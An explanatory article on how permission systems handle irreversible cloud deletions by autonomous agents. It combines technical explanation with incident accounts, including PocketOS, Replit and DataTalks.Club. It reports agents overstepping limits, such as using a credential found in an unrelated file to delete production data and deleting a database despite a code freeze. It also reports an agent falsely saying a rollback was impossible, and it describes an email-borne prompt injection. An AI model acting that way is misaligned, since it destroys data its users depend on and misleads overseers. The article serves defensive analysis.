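# How permission systems judge the impact of irreversible actions by autonomous agents

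## Permissions, resources and what makes an action irreversible

A permission system is the part of a computer service that accepts or refuses each request to use it. Cloud providers rely on permission systems for nearly everything. A provider like Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, disks and databases, which customers create, change and delete by sending short messages over the internet. Deleting a disk that holds ten years of accounts takes the same message as deleting an empty one.

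For a long time, requests came from people or from programs whose every step a person had written. Companies now also give this work to autonomous agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step. An agent can set up a test database, look for the cause of an outage or delete disks that seem unneeded. The provider can check both the kind of operation and the disk a request concerns, but it applies the rules the customer has written. If a rule lets an agent delete disks without specifying which ones, the agent may delete any of them. The harm from a deletion depends on what the disk held and whether anyone can recover the data.

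### From a model's output to a deleted disk

A language model cannot delete anything by itself, because it only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The developer lists the available operations and the input format for each. The model emits a structured request, and an ordinary program runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which may then emit another request. A request to delete a disk might contain little more than the operation's name and the disk's identifier. The request has no effect unless a program acts on it, and a developer can write that program to refuse.

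To act on a cloud account, the program also needs a credential, which is a password or cryptographic key that the provider uses to identify whose request it is. An agent using AWS's toolkit for agents works with the customer's existing credentials. According to AWS, a server it runs receives the agent's request over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside tools. The server authenticates the request and forwards it to the relevant service, here the one that manages disks, which checks the customer's existing permission rules before executing the call. Agents can use more than 15,000 AWS interfaces this way.

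According to AWS's troubleshooting advice, an agent needs the same permissions as a person making the call directly. An agent using an administrator's credential therefore has the administrator's permissions too, unless a rule restricts it. Such rules are possible because the server marks every request that passes through it. One of AWS's sample policies lets agents read stored files but blocks them from deleting any.

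Once the provider has deleted the disk, restoring the agent's conversation to an earlier point does not bring the disk back. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, distinguishes an agent's own context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which may or may not be reversible.

### One delete request, in four parts

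The sample request on AWS's *DeleteVolume* reference page contains the operation's name, the identifier of one disk (which AWS calls a "volume") and parameters that authenticate the caller. Before AWS acts on a request like this, it gathers information about the request and compares it with the customer's rules. AWS's *Processing the request context* groups this information under four headings.

The principal is the person or program that the provider has identified from the credential, which here might be an agent working under the name "storage-cleanup". The action is the operation, in this case DeleteVolume. The resource is the particular thing that the operation affects, here the one disk with that identifier. Conditions cover other facts available at the time of the request, such as the hour, the network address, whether the caller used a second login factor, and any tags, which are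 labels people put on resources and identities to record details like the owner or department. The documentation of Cedar, an open-source language for writing permission rules, summarizes the check as "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?"

According to AWS's *How IAM works*, which describes the company's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), a request from anyone but the account's all-powerful root user fails unless a rule allows it, and a rule that explicitly forbids the request overrides any rules that allow it. If the only rule in force lets "storage-cleanup" delete disks tagged "environment: staging", it can delete a disk with that tag but not a disk tagged "production" or one with no tag. It can't copy the staging disk either, because the rule covers only deletion. AWS gives a similar example, in which a rule lets members of one department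 create one storage container. A matching request succeeds, but a request to delete the container, a request from another department and a request with no department tag all fail.

An administrator can also write an asterisk in place of the resource to cover every disk in the account. The disk's identifier then does not affect the result, although the request still contains it.

Even a carefully written rule can use only the facts that the provider supplies. AWS's *Can I do that with policy?* gives the example of a file upload, where a rule can consider the encryption method in the request but not the file's contents or size. Disks seem to have a similar limit. For the operation that reads a disk's attributes, the facts AWS lists for use in a rule include the disk's tags, size, type and encryption, but not what the data is or whether anyone has a recent copy of it. A tag can substitute for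 this information if someone has added it and it is still correct.

Two common ways of organising such rules differ in which of these facts they rely on. Role-based access control grants permissions to anyone who holds a given role, such as database administrator. Attribute-based access control bases the decision on properties of the caller, the resource or the circumstances, such as the tag in the staging rule above. Trust over IP's *The PARC Information Model* points out that the same four-part check can express both, and in practice an organisation may well use a role to decide who can delete disks and a tag to decide which disks they can delete.

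Least privilege is the principle that each person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. AWS recommends it for agents, but it is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program because the agent's task is vaguer. In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent with permission to read email. It can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on what text it has read. The survey concludes that fixed permissions cannot govern agents adequately. Fixed permissions may not let anyone predict what an agent will do, but a narrow permission still limits the damage the agent can do with it.

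### Why a command is not irreversible in itself

Deleting a disk is a standard example of what administrators often call an irreversible command. AWS rents out disks through its Elastic Block Store (EBS) service. *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026), from the documentation for AWS's European cloud, warns that the data is gone after deletion. The same page gives two exceptions, which together cover many real deletions.

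One exception is a snapshot, a saved copy of the disk at one moment. A customer who took a snapshot last night can build a new disk from it this morning and lose only what changed in between. The other exception is the Recycle Bin, which holds deleted disks for a period that the customer sets in advance. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced support for disks on 20 November 2025; before then, the bin held only snapshots and machine images. A disk restored from the bin is complete, including its tags and permissions. AWS's help page *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?* does not reflect the change and still says that customers cannot restore a deleted disk and can only rebuild it from a snapshot. Whether the same delete command causes a permanent loss or one that takes minutes to undo now depends on what the customer set up beforehand.

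A surviving copy is of little use to someone who cannot restore it. According to AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* (2026), users have no permission by default to work with disks in the Recycle Bin, so an administrator must grant them permission to list the disks and to restore them. An engineer on night duty might therefore see a disk in the bin but be unable to restore it, or might not be able to see it at all. The disk also stays in the bin for only a limited time. In the sample output on that page, a disk enters the bin on 1 December and is permanently deleted on 8 December. If the only colleague with the right permission returns from holiday on 9 December, the deletion has already become irreversible, even though nobody has done anything further.

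Other people's reactions can also make it impossible to restore the earlier state. Suppose a deleted disk held a price list, and customers saw an empty shop for an hour and bought elsewhere. Restoring the disk brings back the prices but not the lost sales. Or suppose a colleague notices the loss, sets up a replacement disk and starts recording new orders on it. Anyone who then puts the old disk back has to deal with two sets of records and may wipe out the newer one. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint on classifying what agents do, report a small instance from their database tests. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action by removing the table also destroyed the row, though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

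Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration, and the cases above follow them fairly closely. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The principal must already have the power to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. *POLAR* (2026) summarises an older, less strict definition from research on automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. That definition doesn't specify who could take those further actions or by when, and an engineer who has lost a disk needs to know both.

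Requiring that an agent be able to undo its action without outside help is arguably too strict for a company's purposes. If an agent can delete disks but not restore them, and an administrator can restore them easily, the company has lost nothing it cannot recover. It makes more sense to call an action irreversible when whoever would have to repair the damage cannot restore the prior state with the means available to them. Reversibility also comes in degrees, so some authors sort actions into graded classes.

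### Permission, harm and recovery

Whether an agent may delete a disk, how much harm the deletion would do, and whether anyone could undo it are separate questions. An agent might have permission to delete an empty test disk with no copy, which would be irreversible but harmless. Deleting a disk that a busy payment system uses may be fully reversible, but the company could still lose an afternoon's business before the disk is restored. A permission system may also block the deletion of a worthless disk simply because nobody wrote a rule to allow it.

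The harm from deleting a disk depends a good deal on which system the disk belongs to. Companies that run software usually keep a production system, which customers use, and a staging system, a copy on which they test changes. The same operation deletes a disk in either. Engineers call everything that an action or a credential could damage its blast radius, and a credential's blast radius can be much larger than that of a single action. If an agent deletes a staging disk, a tester might lose an hour. But if the agent's credential allows it to delete any disk in the account, the credential's blast radius includes production, even if the agent never tries to delete a disk there.

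The delete operation has a "dry run" option that, according to AWS, checks whether the caller has the required permissions and returns one of two error codes, without sending the real request. A successful dry run doesn't show that the deletion is safe, because it gives no information about what is on the disk or whether a snapshot of it exists.

Human staff often hold back from damaging actions that the permission system allows. An employee who is authorised to delete a disk may leave it alone because the timing looks wrong or because a colleague ought to agree first. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that organisations have long depended on this restraint, which rests on professional judgment, supervision and the prospect of losing one's job, and that they cannot assume it in software. Permissions broader than the job requires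 may have been tolerable only because the people who held them seldom used them to the full, so the argument applies even if agents are not reckless.

### Two hundred disks

In a hypothetical case, a company tells an agent to cut its storage bill. The agent lists the disks in the company's cloud account and finds 200 that aren't attached to any machine but that the company still pays for every month. The agent's credential allows it to delete any disk in the account.

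AWS refuses to delete a disk that is attached to a machine, but all 200 disks are unattached, so this built-in safeguard would not stop any of the requests. For each disk, the agent has an identifier, a size, a creation date and sometimes a tag. It has no information about what the disks hold, who might still need them or which ones could be restored, and it has not yet weighed the monthly saving against the harm of a wrong deletion.

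## Why checking only the type of operation fails

Suppose 199 of the 200 disks are no longer needed and one holds the only copy of the company's customer records. The rule on the agent's credential is an operation-only check, which considers the kind of operation and ignores the resource, so it either allows all 200 requests or denies them all. If it allows them, the company loses its customer records, and if it denies them, the company keeps paying for 199 disks it doesn't want.

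A check that looks only at the type of operation can't treat a fatal deletion differently from a harmless one, however its rule is worded. We can write each request as a pair (o, r), where o is the operation and r is the resource. The check is a function of o alone, so it must return the same result for (delete, disk 1) as for (delete, disk 2).

Allowing deletions at random doesn't help much either. If the check allows each deletion with probability p, the chance of a miss (a harmful action that is allowed) is p, and the expected number of false blocks (harmless actions that are blocked) is 199(1 − p). Setting p to 0.1 cuts the risk to the customer records to one in ten, but the company keeps paying for about 179 useless disks.

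Sending every deletion to a person doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer who sees only "delete volume" and a string of random characters has no more information than the rule used. Looking up what the disk holds would let the reviewer judge the deletion's impact, but the check would then be resource-aware. Labeling the delete tool "destructive" has the same limitation as the rule, since the label applies equally to all 200 disks.

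Operation-only checks are useful for blocking operations that an agent's job never requires. An agent that writes weekly reports never needs to delete a disk, so refusing all its disk deletions doesn't interfere with its work. These checks fail when the job includes both harmless and harmful cases of the same operation, as when an agent clears out old disks.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), a position paper on coding agents, describes two harmless cases that looked alarming. Developers on one team had turned off the requirement that they approve each command. While debugging, two of their agents ran DROP TABLE, which deletes a database table, on production systems. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, and the team lost no production data. An alarm for destructive commands would have been wrong both times, even if it covered only production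 systems. The paper presents the story as an anonymised illustration, which doesn't show how common such cases are. It also notes that the same setup could have done real damage on another task.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a single delete request did real damage at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it rented its servers and storage from the hosting company Railway.

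Later accounts differ on the date of the deletion and the agent's task. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, since Crane's post places it on a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April "the day before our incident". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated 27 April. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* describes the task as infrastructure optimisation, but Crane says only that it was "a routine task in our staging environment". He doesn't mention any instruction to clear out unused resources, and says the agent chose to delete something on its own initiative.

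According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during the staging task and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a rented disk like those in the earlier examples. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a credential, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone at PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew that the token also worked for every other Railway operation.

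The agent then sent one request containing the operation volumeDelete and a volume's identifier. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. This also deleted the backups that PocketOS kept through Railway because, as Railway's documentation put it, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He doesn't explain in his post how the production volume's identifier ended up in the request.

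The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, citing a later post by Crane, reports that Railway did recover it. Crane had no way to undo the deletion himself, and for those first 30 hours neither he nor Railway knew that Railway could.

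### What each check could have told apart

The table lists several checks that stood, or could have stood, between the agent and the volume. It shows what information each would have used and whether that was enough to tell this volume from a disposable one.

| Check | In place? | What it used | Could it tell this volume from a disposable one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules in the agent's instructions | Yes | The model's own reading of the rules | Not reliably, and nothing enforced them |
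| Railway's check of the token | Yes | Whether the token was valid for the account | No |
| Approval by a person in Cursor | Unclear | The proposed command, including the volume's identifier | Only if the person looked up the identifier |
| A token limited to domain operations | No | The operation | No, but it would have stopped this request |
| A token limited to staging | No, though Railway offered one | The environment the volume belonged to | Yes, if the volume belonged only to production |
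| Typing the volume's name to confirm | No | The name | Only if whoever typed it knew what the volume was for |
| A warning that a service was using the volume | No | The services that depended on the volume | Probably |

As the fourth row shows, PocketOS is an imperfect example because an operation-only check would have been enough. A token limited to domain operations would have blocked the deletion without any information about the volume. Railway's check was weaker, because a valid account token allowed any operation on any volume in the account. But limiting the operation works here only because the agent didn't need to delete any volumes. If its job had been to delete old staging volumes, it would have needed permission to use volumeDelete, and an operation-only check could not have distinguished those volumes from any others.

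Limiting the token to staging might not have worked, because the token needed access to production if the domains belonged to live services. A writer at The Daily WTF, a website about programming disasters, created tokens on Railway and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment. A token for managing production domains could therefore also delete production volumes.

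Confirmation by name has a different weakness, since an agent that can find a token can usually find a name too. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to a person. That would have involved a person, but they would still have needed to know what the volume held. The warning in the last row comes closer to what's missing, because it is based on a fact about this particular volume. It would presumably also appear for a busy staging database, but probably not for a forgotten one.

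Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, argue that a check must cover the values an agent passes to a tool as well as the choice of tool. Their system compares those values with what the user intended, so it can block a value that the user never authorised even if it comes from a trusted source. A volume identifier copied from a company's own files could easily be such a value. The system also sometimes stops legitimate work. When it couldn't trace or resolve a destination, 46.7% of harmless tasks succeeded without a person's confirmation and 93.3% with it. The tests used largely artificial examples, and the researchers supplied the user's true intent, which a working system would have to infer.

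### An instruction is not a permission control

Crane says that the agent was working under both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own rules for the project. One of them prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The model was given these rules as text, but Railway's servers never received them, so the rules did not limit what the token could do.

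The same gap had shown up in July 2025 at Replit, a platform on which people build software with an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it to build an application and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts that the agent deleted the application's production database anyway and then told him that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible, but the rollback worked.

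Lemkin's freeze had not changed the agent's access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, according to Fortune (2025). If the separation works, an agent working on the development copy cannot reach the production database, even if it ignores every instruction.

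After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The reply contained a list of the rules the agent had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. The Daily WTF objects that a language model asked to explain itself produces plausible text, and that this one could list the rules because they were already in the text it was working from. The objection seems right, since the reply was written after the event to answer Crane's question and isn't evidence of what led to the request. Replit's agent was wrong about whether a rollback would work, which is much easier to check. A record of the PocketOS agent's steps before the deletion would be more useful, but Crane's post includes only the final command.

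### The confused deputy

The PocketOS token was made for one purpose and used for another, a kind of failure that programmers have known about for decades. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns code into something the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

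Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output to it. The user presumably had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so it allowed the write, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had authority from the company to write statistics and authority from the user to write the user's output, but no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. The operating system's check was partly resource-aware because it could identify the file, but it had no information that the compiler was writing on the user's behalf. Identifying the resource is therefore necessary in cases like the 200 disks, but it isn't always enough.

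Hardy rejects the obvious patches. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to want output there. Blocking the billing file by name wouldn't protect the other sensitive files in the directory or those added later. He recommends capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without a capability for the billing file couldn't provide one.

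Whether PocketOS counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy as one who has a privilege that the user lacks and exercises it as a consequence of the user's request. A privilege is a pair of an object and a right, such as one volume and the right to delete it. Crane could presumably have deleted the volume himself, so if he set the task, PocketOS does not meet this definition. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes tying an agent's permissions to the purpose of a task, uses a looser definition that covers authority exercised for another party or another purpose, and PocketOS fits it well.

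*Proof-of-Continuity* formally treats a token as a set of object-and-right pairs, any of which the holder may use. PocketOS meant its token's set to contain only its domains, with the rights to add and remove them. The problem was that the actual set also contained every volume in the account, with the right to delete it. Railway's servers could check whether the request was in the actual set, but they had no record of the intended one. Anyone who finds a capability left in a file can misuse it too, but a capability for domains could not have been used to delete a volume.

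Research on confused deputies mostly deals with attackers who trick an agent, which did not happen at PocketOS. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only restriction, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service can identify the caller but has no way to detect that the instruction came from an email. Railway was in a similar position, but the unwanted instruction came from the agent's own attempt at a repair.

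### Who was at fault

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. He argues that Cursor's advertised protections against destructive actions did not work. Railway let one request destroy a production volume without confirmation, deleted the backups with it, and issued tokens that customers could not restrict by operation, environment or resource. "Every token is effectively root", he writes, meaning that each has unlimited power over the account.

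Critics think Crane was partly to blame. *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (genxjamerican, 2026) points to Railway's documentation, which said that only one type of token reached everything in an account and that narrower ones were available. The same documentation described the backup feature as new and still under development, which was a reason to keep a copy somewhere else. The Daily WTF adds that PocketOS shouldn't have left the token where an agent could find it, though it also faults Railway for deleting backups together with the volume. When critics said that he had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (Information Age). That may be true, but an agent can use any credential stored in a file it can read.

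On his blog, the programmer idiallo asks the founder of PocketOS why he had an operation that could delete his whole production database, and complains that the founder's post took no responsibility. A commenter objects that the operation belonged to the platform and that PocketOS was only a customer. The blogger also describes a mistake of his own from 2010, when he meant to remove a duplicate folder of code but edited the wrong earlier command and deleted the main copy. Deleting a folder was an ordinary operation, but he had picked the wrong folder. A colleague reversed the deletion the same day.

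In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that the token had the widest scope Railway offered and that a narrower one existed, so Crane was wrong that every token had unlimited power. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required. Crane was right that he couldn't have limited an ordinary token to domain operations.

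Crane says the backups were stored on the deleted volume, but Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway kept separate offsite copies for disasters. The recovery shows that usable data survived somewhere. PocketOS could have protected itself by keeping a recent backup with another company. Railway could also have delayed the deletion, as it already did for 48 hours when volumes were deleted through its website.

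Railway has since extended that delay to requests like the agent's. Abdelwahab also promises to make each token's level of access clearer, but he doesn't announce a token limited to particular operations. He notes that people know production and staging differ, "even when the API treats them the same".

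## How cloud cleanup and cost-saving automation deletes the wrong things

Cleanup automation is software that finds and removes cloud resources nobody seems to need. It can be an agent, like the one with the 200 disks, or a script that applies a few fixed rules every night. It usually has permission to delete, so the permission system doesn't stop it from deleting the wrong resource. Seven mistakes account for much of what goes wrong. Some of the best-documented cases come from jobs unrelated to saving money, but a cost-saving job could easily make the same mistakes.

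### Idle disks that are still in use

A cleanup tool treats a disk as idle if it has had no activity during a limited period called the look-back window. The tool relies on activity because it has no direct way to tell whether anyone needs the disk.

Suppose the accounts department uses a disk only one day in every 90, to close the quarter. A randomly chosen 14-day window has a 14/90 chance of including that day, so the disk looks idle in 84% of such windows. It still looks idle in 64% of 32-day windows. In general, a disk used once every T days looks idle in a w-day window with probability 1 − w/T if w is less than T, and never looks idle if w is T or more.

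| How often the disk is used | 14-day window | 32-day window | 93-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Every 90 days | 84% | 64% | 0% |
| Every 365 days | 96% | 91% | 75% |

These windows are realistic. In 2025, AWS's recommendation tool, Compute Optimizer, looked back 14 days by default, which customers could extend to 32 days, or to 93 for a fee. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Advisor, looked back seven days by default when evaluating virtual machines, and customers could choose up to 90.

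The percentages also make the tool look safer than it is, because they describe a single check. A tool that runs every day with a 14-day window will flag the accounts disk on 76 days out of every 90. If it deletes whatever it flags, it will delete the disk within the first quarter.

Extending the window from 14 to 93 days is cheap by comparison, since it means paying for each abandoned disk for about 11 more weeks. But it helps little with annual jobs and not at all with standby systems, which are supposed to sit idle until something breaks. A full year of activity records for the accounts disk would show four short bursts about 90 days apart, revealing that it is still in use. A tool that keeps only two weeks of measurements can't find that pattern, whether it runs on a language model or on fixed rules.

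### Missing and misspelled tags

Many cleanup rules rely on tags, and a small change in wording can change what they delete. "Delete idle disks tagged staging" and "delete idle disks not tagged production" sound almost the same, and they have the same effect on disks that have either tag. But only the second rule deletes idle disks that have neither tag.

| Environment tag on an idle disk | "Tagged staging" | "Not tagged production" |
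|---|---|---|
| staging | Deletes | Deletes |
| production | Keeps | Keeps |
| prod | Keeps | Deletes |
| No tag | Keeps | Deletes |
| staging, on a disk that is really production | Deletes | Deletes |

The second rule turns a missing label into permission to delete. It's tempting because untagged disks are where much of the waste is likely to be. A disk that nobody has labelled may well be one that nobody looks after. But it may also be older than the company's tagging rules, or an engineer may have rebuilt it from a snapshot during an outage and had more urgent things to do than copy the labels across. (Permission policies face the same choice about missing tags, which comes up again under limiting access by resource.)

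Counting the tags before deleting anything would expose the problem. If the 200 disks are tagged 150 "staging", 38 "production", three "prod" and nine blank, the two rules give different results for only 12 disks, which a person can check in an afternoon. The case in the last row of the table is harder because no rule based on tags can catch a wrong tag that looks right. The tool would need other evidence, such as which machine last used the disk.

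### A stale inventory or the wrong environment

In February 2026, an agent destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform to move a second website to AWS. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description, and records the resources it manages in a state file. Its "plan" command compares the description with that file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything the file lists.

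Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice. This saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the file, Terraform had no record of any existing resources and started creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

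Grigorev told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, and it started removing them through AWS's command line. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then switched to terraform destroy, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev let it go ahead because it made sense to him that Terraform should remove the duplicates it had created.

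The command destroyed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS restored the database 24 hours later.

The agent's reasoning was correct for the first state file but wrong for the second, even though the command was the same. "terraform destroy" doesn't name any resources, so approving it based on those two words alone would have been another check of the operation without its targets.

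The list of targets would have been enough to reveal the mistake, because the duplicates were about an hour old and the database held years of coursework. Terraform can show such a list and wait for confirmation, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview with him, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests.

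This is the closest documented case to the 200 disks, since the agent's task was to clean up unwanted resources. A Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes an agent that confused two environments in a different way in July 2026. (The quotation means "The database is destroyed. I am to blame.") A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database, which was hosted on Supabase. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the layout of a database's tables.

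For some comparisons, Prisma uses a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes and then rebuilds from a folder of past changes to the database's structure. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address. Prisma then wiped all 22 tables in the live database, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources. This account comes from a single Reddit post, so the details are somewhat uncertain.

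The command was called "migrate diff", which sounds as though it only makes a comparison. But in the request, the supposedly disposable database had the same address as the live one. An ordinary program could have caught the danger by comparing the two addresses.

Prisma, the company behind the tool, describes another case in which an agent was asked to change one field and ended up dropping 87 tables. A settings file pointed at production, and "nothing in the tool knew or checked". Prisma also admits that its own error messages made things worse. When a warning stopped a command running unattended, the message included the option for skipping the warning. A person might have stopped to think, but for an agent trying to finish its task, the message was effectively instructions.

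An inventory can also become outdated while a job is running. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which two agents work on the same virtual machine. The first wants to remove it permanently, while the second wants to delete it and create a replacement. If the second agent deletes the machine first, the first agent's request fails with an error that doesn't indicate another agent is involved. The first agent keeps retrying and eventually deletes the replacement.

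Li and colleagues propose a layer between agents and the provider that tracks every session's pending changes and holds back those that conflict. A simpler precaution would catch many such cases in the 200-disk job. If the agent makes its list at nine and reaches disk 140 at three, it can check whether anyone has used that disk since nine before deleting it.

### The wrong identifiers in a bulk job

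On 5 April 2022, an ordinary script, with no AI agent involved, deleted 883 sites at Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira. The sites belonged to 775 customers, and the deletions took 23 minutes.

Atlassian's engineers had meant to remove an app called Insight from those sites. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* reports that one team asked for the deactivation and another carried it out, and that the script received identifiers for entire sites instead of for the app. According to Atlassian's post-incident review, the deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted the matching app or site without warning which it was about to delete.

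Colleagues had reviewed the script before it ran, but they focused on which interface it called and how, which was in effect an operation-only check. Nobody checked what the identifiers referred to. Looking up a single one would have shown that it referred to an entire customer site instead of one app.

The second mistake was running the script in the wrong mode. The script could either mark items for deletion, which left them recoverable, or delete them permanently, and iTnews reports that it ran in the permanent mode. (The article gives the company's early figure of about 400 affected customers.) A progress report from Atlassian (2022) later that year says the company had reduced the number of services that could perform deletions and was preparing a delay before any site deletion took effect.

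### A blank field that sets an end date

In May 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than half a million members, lost a large part of its computing systems at Google Cloud. According to Google Cloud's account, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff left a field blank in an internal tool when they set up these systems, and the tool assigned a fixed term of one year. When the term ended, Google's software deleted the systems automatically. UniSuper received no warning because it hadn't requested the deletion, and Google sent warnings only for deletions that customers requested.

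No AI agent was involved here either. The mistake was in a request to create something, made a year before the deletion. When the deletion happened, no person or agent was proposing an action that a reviewer could have stopped, so examining delete requests would not have prevented it.

Cost-saving rules can cause the same problem. A company might give every test system a default life of 30 days so that forgotten ones are deleted automatically. If somebody then builds a production system from the test template and doesn't change the default, it will also be deleted after 30 days.

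The UniSuper problem was detectable at any time that year, because the system had an end date even though its owner expected to keep it. Searching for production resources with end dates is easy for anyone who can see that field. Google later reviewed its other customers' systems of this type and withdrew the internal tool.

### Removing everything that isn't on a list

Suppose the company with the 200 disks asks each team which disks it needs, collects 40 names and tells the agent to delete the other 160. This is quick and removes disks that nobody remembers, but it also deletes any disk that a team needs and forgot to list.

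If each of the 40 needed disks independently has a 2% chance of being left off the list of disks to keep, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If the agent instead deletes only disks that somebody has listed as unneeded, and people forget to list 2% of the 160 useless disks, the company keeps and pays for about three disks it doesn't want. This second method can still delete a needed disk if someone lists it by mistake, but not because someone forgot to list it.

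The list also goes out of date. A disk created on Tuesday isn't on Monday's list, so automation following the first instruction deletes it by Wednesday.

The Supabase deletion shows this on a small scale. Prisma rebuilt the database using an old folder of past layout changes as the list of tables that should exist. Antipov reports that two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the folder had no record of them, while the tables it listed came back empty.

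Comparing dates would catch many of these errors, since whoever wrote the list can't have considered anything created after it. Comparing totals would also catch many of them. If the company expected about 100 deletions and the agent proposes 160, somebody has probably forgotten something.

### Dependants and backups

Deleting one cloud resource often deletes others. A resource can contain other resources, be attached to them or supply something they need, and the provider may delete some of these along with it. Others remain but stop working.

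Grigorev expected to find a snapshot from the previous night, because AWS took one at two every morning. The event log showed that the backup had run, but he couldn't open it. AWS support told him that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, though they later found a copy on their side that he couldn't see. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call also deleted both the database and its backups in the PocketOS case. An agent carried out the deletion in both cases, but the provider's service was set up to delete the backups along with the database, and would have done the same for a person or a script.

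Cost reports make it harder to notice that one resource depends on another, because they usually price each resource separately. For example, a nightly job might build the company's test systems from an old snapshot that costs $3 a month. The report would show only the small saving from deleting the snapshot, but without it the job would fail and none of the testers could work the next morning.

A permission system should check everything that a deletion would remove or break, including indirect dependents. When an agent proposed removing an old database at DataTalks.Club, this check should have covered whether the backups would be deleted too and whether the data would still exist anywhere else. Li and colleagues propose storing dependencies between resources in a graph and using it to hold back a deletion that conflicts with another agent's work. Such a graph only covers dependencies that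 somebody has recorded. It wouldn't show, for example, that the accountants use a disk's identifier once a quarter from a spreadsheet they pasted it into.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes made by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro act on a problem, and it had decided to delete and recreate an environment. Although the outage affected a cost-tracking tool, it was not a failure of cost-saving automation.

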